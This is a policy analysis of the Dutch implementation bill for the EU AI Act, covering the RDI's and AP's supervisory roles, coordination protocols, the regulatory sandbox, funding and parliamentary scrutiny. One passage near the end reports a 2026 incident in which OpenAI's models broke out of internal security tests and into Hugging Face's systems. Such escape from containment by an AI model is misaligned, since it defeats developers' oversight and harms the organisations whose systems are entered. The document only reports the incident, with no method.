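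The bill limits the minister's power to set policy rules for the AP but contains no similar limit for the RDI. Under Article 6.2, the minister can set policy rules for the AP's AI work only on the regulatory sandbox and on cooperation and coordination, and cannot set any for its AI work in areas such as policing and migration. The minister therefore cannot set policy rules for the AP's decisions on inspections and fines.

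Some protection exists outside the bill. Under the government's general instructions on national inspectorates, ministers must not stop a particular investigation or dictate its findings. A company can also challenge a fine in court, and a magistrate must approve the most intrusive measures. But a court can only review what the RDI does, so if a minister quietly discouraged an investigation, there would probably be no decision to challenge. The instructions address that danger, but they are internal rules that a cabinet can change without passing a law.

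The minister also has influence over the RDI's priorities, because the head of the RDI submits its multi-year plan to the minister for approval, according to a note to the minister, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Meerjarenplan 2025-2029 Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur* (2024). Parliament also receives the plan, which makes any interference at that stage easier to notice.

The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat called the RDI an independent supervisor in a letter of June 2026, and the Raad voor de rechtspraak describes an independent system of supervision as one of the bill's aims. In the April letter to parliament, the government discussed independence for the courts, policing and migration, and AI supervision within the AP, but not for the RDI.

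The designation can probably be reconciled with the Act. Article 70 concerns how an authority uses its powers and does not require it to be separate from a ministry. The Act sets stricter conditions on who may supervise AI in policing and migration, which suggests that less separation is acceptable elsewhere. But compliance would depend on ministers following rules that are not in the bill. An article forbidding the minister to give instructions in individual AI cases would remove most of the objection, and would change little if ministers already refrain from giving them.

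### Progress of the bill

The bill was still a draft in mid-July 2026, when the Raad voor de rechtspraak gave its advice. The government still had to revise it, get the cabinet's approval and ask the Council of State for its opinion, after which both houses of parliament had to debate and vote on it. The law is therefore very unlikely to be in force in December 2026. The draft gives no date because Article 9.2, on entry into force, is blank.

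Funding problems could delay the bill further. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat wrote in April that it could submit the bill to parliament only once it had funding for the whole plan. The future authorities were still working out what their tasks would cost, and the government had not decided whether to provide extra money or make them shift funds from other work. In the Tweede Kamer's written questions, the left-wing PRO group considered it unrealistic to expect supervision without considerably higher costs. PRO and the VVD also asked whether the European Commission might take action against the Netherlands for being late.

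Until the law takes effect, the RDI cannot use its new powers or fine anyone under the AI Act. This has little effect on its supervision of high-risk systems for now, because the rules for them do not apply before December 2027. The RDI can still act under telecom and product law, for example against an unstable network or an unsafe radio device, whether or not AI caused the problem.

The RDI's work on notified bodies is more urgent. The AI Act's provisions on these bodies have applied since August 2025, but the Netherlands will have no authority to recognise certifiers of biometric systems until the bill becomes law. Bodies that apply for recognition will need time to be assessed, and providers will then need time to have their systems certified before December 2027. If the bill becomes law late in 2027, providers that need a notified body will probably have to find one in another EU country.

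The RDI has had to plan without knowing when its new tasks will begin. In *Verantwoord verweven?*, the RDI's plan for 2026 and after, Inspector-General Angeline van Dijk wrote that part of its supervision was still being prepared, but that it was already pointing out risks ahead of new rules. Its next plan covers 2027 to 2031, when the high-risk rules take effect. *Meerjarenplan Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI)* (2026), the letter of 26 October presenting that plan to parliament, summarises the RDI's work as ensuring that digital infrastructure is available, continuous and reliable in both the European and the Caribbean Netherlands. The summary does not include staff numbers or a budget for the AI Act.

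## Coordination between the RDI, the AP and other regulators

Under the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, the RDI and the AP would coordinate supervision of the AI Act by organising consultation, sharing knowledge and encouraging a common reading of the rules. They would have no authority over the other market surveillance authorities, so if the NVWA decided that a toy with AI complied with the Act and the RDI disagreed, the NVWA's decision would stand.

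The AP and the RDI had not asked for more than this. In their first letter, in 2023, they wrote that the responsible authority should take the lead whenever it uses its powers, and that coordination must not weaken its final responsibility. In written questions, some members of the Tweede Kamer wondered whether that would be enough. The right-wing party JA21 asked how the AP and the RDI could enforce coordination, and the social-liberal D66 asked whether they could issue joint guidelines on interpretation. The bill would allow them to do so, but the guidelines would bind other authorities only if those authorities had agreed to follow them.

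### The contact point and the shared tasks

The RDI would be the single point of contact for anyone with a question about AI Act supervision. A school with doubts about its grading software, for example, could ask the RDI, which would refer it to the AP. This partly answers the Christian Democratic party CDA, which asked how companies and citizens would know which supervisor they needed.

The RDI would have to forward some complaints to the EU's AI Office. A company that builds its product on another firm's general-purpose model can complain that the model's provider is breaking the Act, and the AI Office handles such complaints. The AP and RDI asked the ministries to find out whether forwarding such complaints needs a basis in Dutch law. The bill's chapter on information sharing covers only Dutch bodies, so the RDI would have to rely on EU law to forward them.

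Article 5.4 gives the RDI (formally the minister) and the AP three joint tasks. They would coordinate supervision within the Netherlands, contribute to consistent application of the Act across the EU, and help the other market surveillance authorities build expertise and infrastructure. They could develop knowledge or testing facilities themselves and make them available to those authorities. An NLA inspector examining AI in a lift could ask the RDI for technical help, but the NLA would still decide whether the lift complied.

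In 2023 the AP and RDI proposed that the RDI specialise in the technical side of product supervision and the AP in fundamental rights and public values. They later suggested that regulators lend each other staff.

The RDI and the AP, as the two coordinators, would have to set out how they will cooperate in a published protocol. They would not be equals, because the minister could set policy rules for the AP's coordination work, while the AP would have no comparable power over the minister. If the RDI and the AP disagreed about how to coordinate, the minister, who is formally one of the two parties, could settle much of the matter with a general rule.

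European coordination centres on the AI Board, where member state representatives advise on applying the Act consistently. The AP and RDI wanted to run a national secretariat that would prepare the Dutch contribution and involve all the regulators, including the sectoral supervisors, and they asked for a legal basis to guarantee that involvement. The bill includes a general task of contributing to consistency in the EU but does not provide for a secretariat, so sectoral supervisors would have no legal right to take part in the preparation.

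### A separate branch within the AP

The AP already coordinates the supervision of algorithms through a directorate, the Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes. Its staff identify risks to fundamental rights and public values across sectors and build expertise on them. When the AP takes action against an algorithm today, it uses its powers under privacy law, which apply only where personal data are involved.

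The AI Act would give the AP a second set of enforcement powers, which the government wants to keep separate from its privacy powers. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat described AI supervision as independent of privacy supervision and equal in rank to it. The bill would give one AP board member a veto over AI decisions and require the AP to separate its AI Act work from its other work at staff level. Only operational management and support services could serve both. The AP's advisory council would also have to advise on trustworthy AI, including support for innovation.

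This separation should stop AI supervision from becoming a sideline of privacy enforcement, but it would also require the AP to coordinate internally. For example, a facial recognition system might break both the AI Act and privacy law, and two branches of the AP would then examine the same product. Because the AP is also a fundamental rights authority, its privacy staff might need documents that its AI staff had obtained from the provider. The AP and RDI acknowledged that the AP would have to take account of these roles in its internal organisation. The CDA asked how the arrangement would work in practice, which the bill largely leaves to the AP.

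### Protocols and information sharing

Article 5.1 would require the authorities with formal tasks under the AI Act to record their working arrangements in a protocol and publish it in the Staatscourant, the government gazette. The protocol would have to include agreements on interpreting the Act's terms as uniformly as possible. These authorities could also share information from their AI Act work with each other if the recipient needed it for its own tasks under the Act. The fundamental rights authorities would make separate protocols with each other and with the AI Act authorities.

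The AP and RDI wanted the agreements to cover much more, such as when regulators tell each other about incidents and investigations, what they do when their powers overlap, and how they share staff and research facilities. One aim was to spare companies duplicate requests for information. The authorities could still include all of this in their protocol voluntarily.

The bill differs most from the advice in how it treats sectoral supervisors, such as the Inspectorate of Education. The advisers called the role of these supervisors indispensable and warned that cooperation with them would need its own firm legal basis, because they fall outside the Act's formal structure.

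| Subject | What the AP and RDI asked for | What the bill provides |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation agreement | A legal basis for one agreement among all regulators involved, with additional bilateral agreements | A compulsory protocol for AI Act authorities, and protocols for fundamental rights authorities where necessary |
| Information from and to sectoral supervisors | A broad legal basis, with legal obstacles removed where possible | Optional sharing between bodies that a ministerial regulation names, where necessary for their tasks |
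| Priorities | A say for sectoral supervisors | No provision |
| Disagreements over a case | Room for a procedure in the agreement | No provision |

The heading of Article 5.2 mentions both cooperation and data sharing with other authorities, but the article covers only data. The Inspectorate of Education could not use the article to share its inspectors' findings in schools with the AP until a minister issued the necessary regulation. The ministry wrote in April that agreements with sectoral supervisors were an obvious step, but the bill does not require anyone to make them.

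The NLA would be an AI Act authority for lifts but only a sectoral supervisor for recruitment software. Its lift inspectors could therefore share their AI Act findings with the AP under Article 5.1, while the narrower rules of Article 5.2 would apply to information its labour inspectors gathered about recruitment software.

In its feasibility test of June 2026, the AFM objected that the draft explanatory memorandum relies on the general duty of secrecy in Dutch administrative law, whereas financial law binds the AFM to stricter rules. It wants those rules to cover its AI work too. It also wants to use what it learns under the AI Act in its other financial supervision, and to share confidential information with supervisors abroad under certain conditions. The AP and RDI had already recognised that financial law limits data sharing. Strict secrecy makes it easier for the AFM to obtain information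 from companies, but could make it harder to warn the AP about a system that both banks and other businesses use.

### A faulty grading system

The advisers give the example of a crisis in which nearly all secondary schools use a faulty grading system. Under the bill, only the AP could use the AI Act to order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system. Because the system may discriminate against some pupils, the AP would also have to inform and cooperate with the Institute for Human Rights.

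Under the Act, no authority could keep the system running for the sake of the schools. The schools would have to find another way to grade their pupils, and the Inspectorate of Education would oversee this. The inspectorate could also tell the AP when a withdrawal would do the most damage. The AP and RDI wanted the inspectorate and the AP to design the intervention together, so that teaching could continue while the risks were brought under control. For instance, the AP might immediately stop schools from using the system for final grades but give the provider time to repair it for practice tests.

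Article 79 of the AI Act gives a provider at most 15 working days to take corrective action. If the provider has not done enough by then, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system, so the AP could not delay its decision for long.

JA21 asked which supervisor would lead when powers overlap. In this case, the AP would decide about the system, and the inspectorate would have no formal say even if it disagreed.

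The advisers suggested that regulators agree in advance to warn each other of planned interventions, consult on them and follow a set procedure for resolving disputes. They added that the regulators' different legal foundations would affect how they could settle a dispute. The bill contains no dispute procedure, and the inspectorate would not have to be a party to the compulsory protocol. Since the AP would be a party to the dispute, the RDI could try to mediate as the other coordinator, but it could not impose a solution. The inspectorate could take its objections to the Minister of Education, who has no authority over the AP's decision either.

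### The joint sandbox

The market surveillance authorities would run one regulatory sandbox for all sectors. According to the ministry's letter, it would offer legal and technical advice but no computing facilities or data, and the authorities could not suspend any rules. These limits largely answer the VVD's questions about where a physical sandbox would be and whether the whole country could become one.

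Each authority would handle the systems it would later supervise. If a system concerned several authorities, such as the wireless insulin pump that both the IGJ and the RDI might supervise, Article 4.1 would allow either of them to admit the developer after notifying the other, which could not veto the decision. If the developer wanted to reuse personal data under the Act's special rule for sandboxes, the AP would have to advise on whether the conditions were met.

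The AP and RDI had proposed a more closely coordinated process in which one authority would lead each project and all regulators would be invited to join. The AP and RDI would have supported the projects and monitored consistency. The bill does not require a lead authority or an invitation, although the minister could add procedural rules and choose a single authority to receive applications.

Each authority could also limit its capacity and would have to refuse applications above that limit. If the RDI had reached its limit but the IGJ had not, the IGJ could apparently still admit the insulin pump, but the developer might get no advice on the pump's radio functions.

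The sandbox cannot open in this form while the bill is a draft, because the authorities that are to run it have not yet been appointed. In June 2026 the AFM wrote that it could not predict how many financial firms would use the sandbox, which still had to be designed. The deadline for opening the sandbox is now 2 August 2027.

### General-purpose models and systemic risk

Enforcement is further along at the European level. *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen* (Monterie, 2026) reported that the Commission began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. If a Dutch company builds a recruitment tool on OpenAI's model, the AP would supervise the tool and the AI Office would supervise the model. The AP could ask the AI Office for information about the model or request an investigation, but could not order OpenAI to change it.

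The AP and RDI still considered national expertise on these models necessary, because an inspector who does not understand a model cannot properly judge a tool built on it. They also argued that the AI Office's oversight is limited, because the Act exempts open-source models from some duties and there are too many models for the office to examine each one. These two arguments are weakest for the most powerful models, since the open-source exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk and there are far fewer such models. Since the advice, the Omnibus has also reduced the national role by extending the AI Office's remit.

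Systemic risks are large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause across society. The AP and RDI expected the effects to appear first at national level, where regulators see how people use the models. For example, recruitment tools from several companies might all reject older applicants because they rely on the same model. A regulator looking at one company might see an isolated fault, while one that compared the cases could trace it to the model. The AP and RDI therefore wanted to build expertise on systemic risk together and work on it with the AI Office and within the AI Board. The bill does not mention this task separately, but the general task of building expertise could cover it.

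This approach works best for harm that spreads through ordinary use. It would be less useful for an incident like the one in 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of internal security tests and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That danger arose at the developer, before any Dutch regulator could have noticed a pattern among users.

The incident led to questions in both houses of parliament. On 25 September, Nicolaï, a senator for the Party for the Animals, asked the government which Dutch and European bodies could detect, investigate and, if necessary, immediately stop a threat from autonomous AI (Nicolaï, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï*). The senator also asked whether the intelligence services should revise their December 2024 assessment that there was a very small chance of autonomous AI affecting national security.

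The government was already struggling to answer similar questions from the lower house on time. On 14 September, Aerdts postponed answers about AI models breaking into organisations because the bodies concerned needed to do further analysis (*Uitstel beantwoording vragen van de leden El Boujdaini en Zwinkels*, 2026). Later that month, Aerdts delayed answers on the safety risks of advanced AI because ministries still had to consult each other (*Uitstel beantwoording vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico’s*, 2026).

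The bill would address only a small part of Nicolaï's question. The RDI and the AP would coordinate supervision of the AI Act, but neither could use the Act to shut down a general-purpose model. Under existing law, the RDI could check whether a Dutch telecom company had protected its network against such an attack. The bill does not specify how the two regulators would work with the intelligence services in an emergency.

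### Workload and the feasibility tests

The government asked every prospective market surveillance authority to test whether it could carry out its new tasks. The AFM named close cooperation as one of the conditions for doing so. It would need an additional protocol with DNB and probably others with the AP, the RDI and the Institute for Human Rights. Its main concern was that two regulators might disagree on whether a system is high-risk.

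The AFM had budgeted for four full-time staff for its AI Act work in 2025–2028. After several exploratory investigations, it found that it would need more from 2027, though it could not yet say how many. It plans to find the extra staff within its existing budget and to review the costs in the third quarter of 2027. It also needs a system for receiving reports of serious incidents, but could not estimate the cost. It attributed part of the uncertainty to not knowing how much effort the AP and the RDI can put into setting up the cooperation and the sandbox.

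The AFM also objected that the bill gives it no power to publish warnings and sanctions under the AI Act, as it can under financial law. In its experience, publication makes supervision considerably more effective, and the AI Act leaves room for national law to allow it.

The tests by the RDI and the AP also matter to the authorities that rely on them for expertise, because a staff shortage at either would affect those authorities too. In the Tweede Kamer's written questions, PRO pointed out that the AP had repeatedly asked for more money for its existing work and feared that it would have to choose between its tasks. D66 asked the government to confirm that new tasks would not put existing supervision under pressure. JA21 noted that AI specialists are scarce, a problem that extra money alone would not solve. Sharing specialists through the RDI and the AP would let each authority recruit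 fewer, but only if the two coordinators can hire enough themselves.

The question of resources came up again in the debate on the ministry's 2027 budget. On 17 November, El Boujdaini and Kathmann (2026) proposed in *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s* that the government assess what supervision of the AI Act requires.
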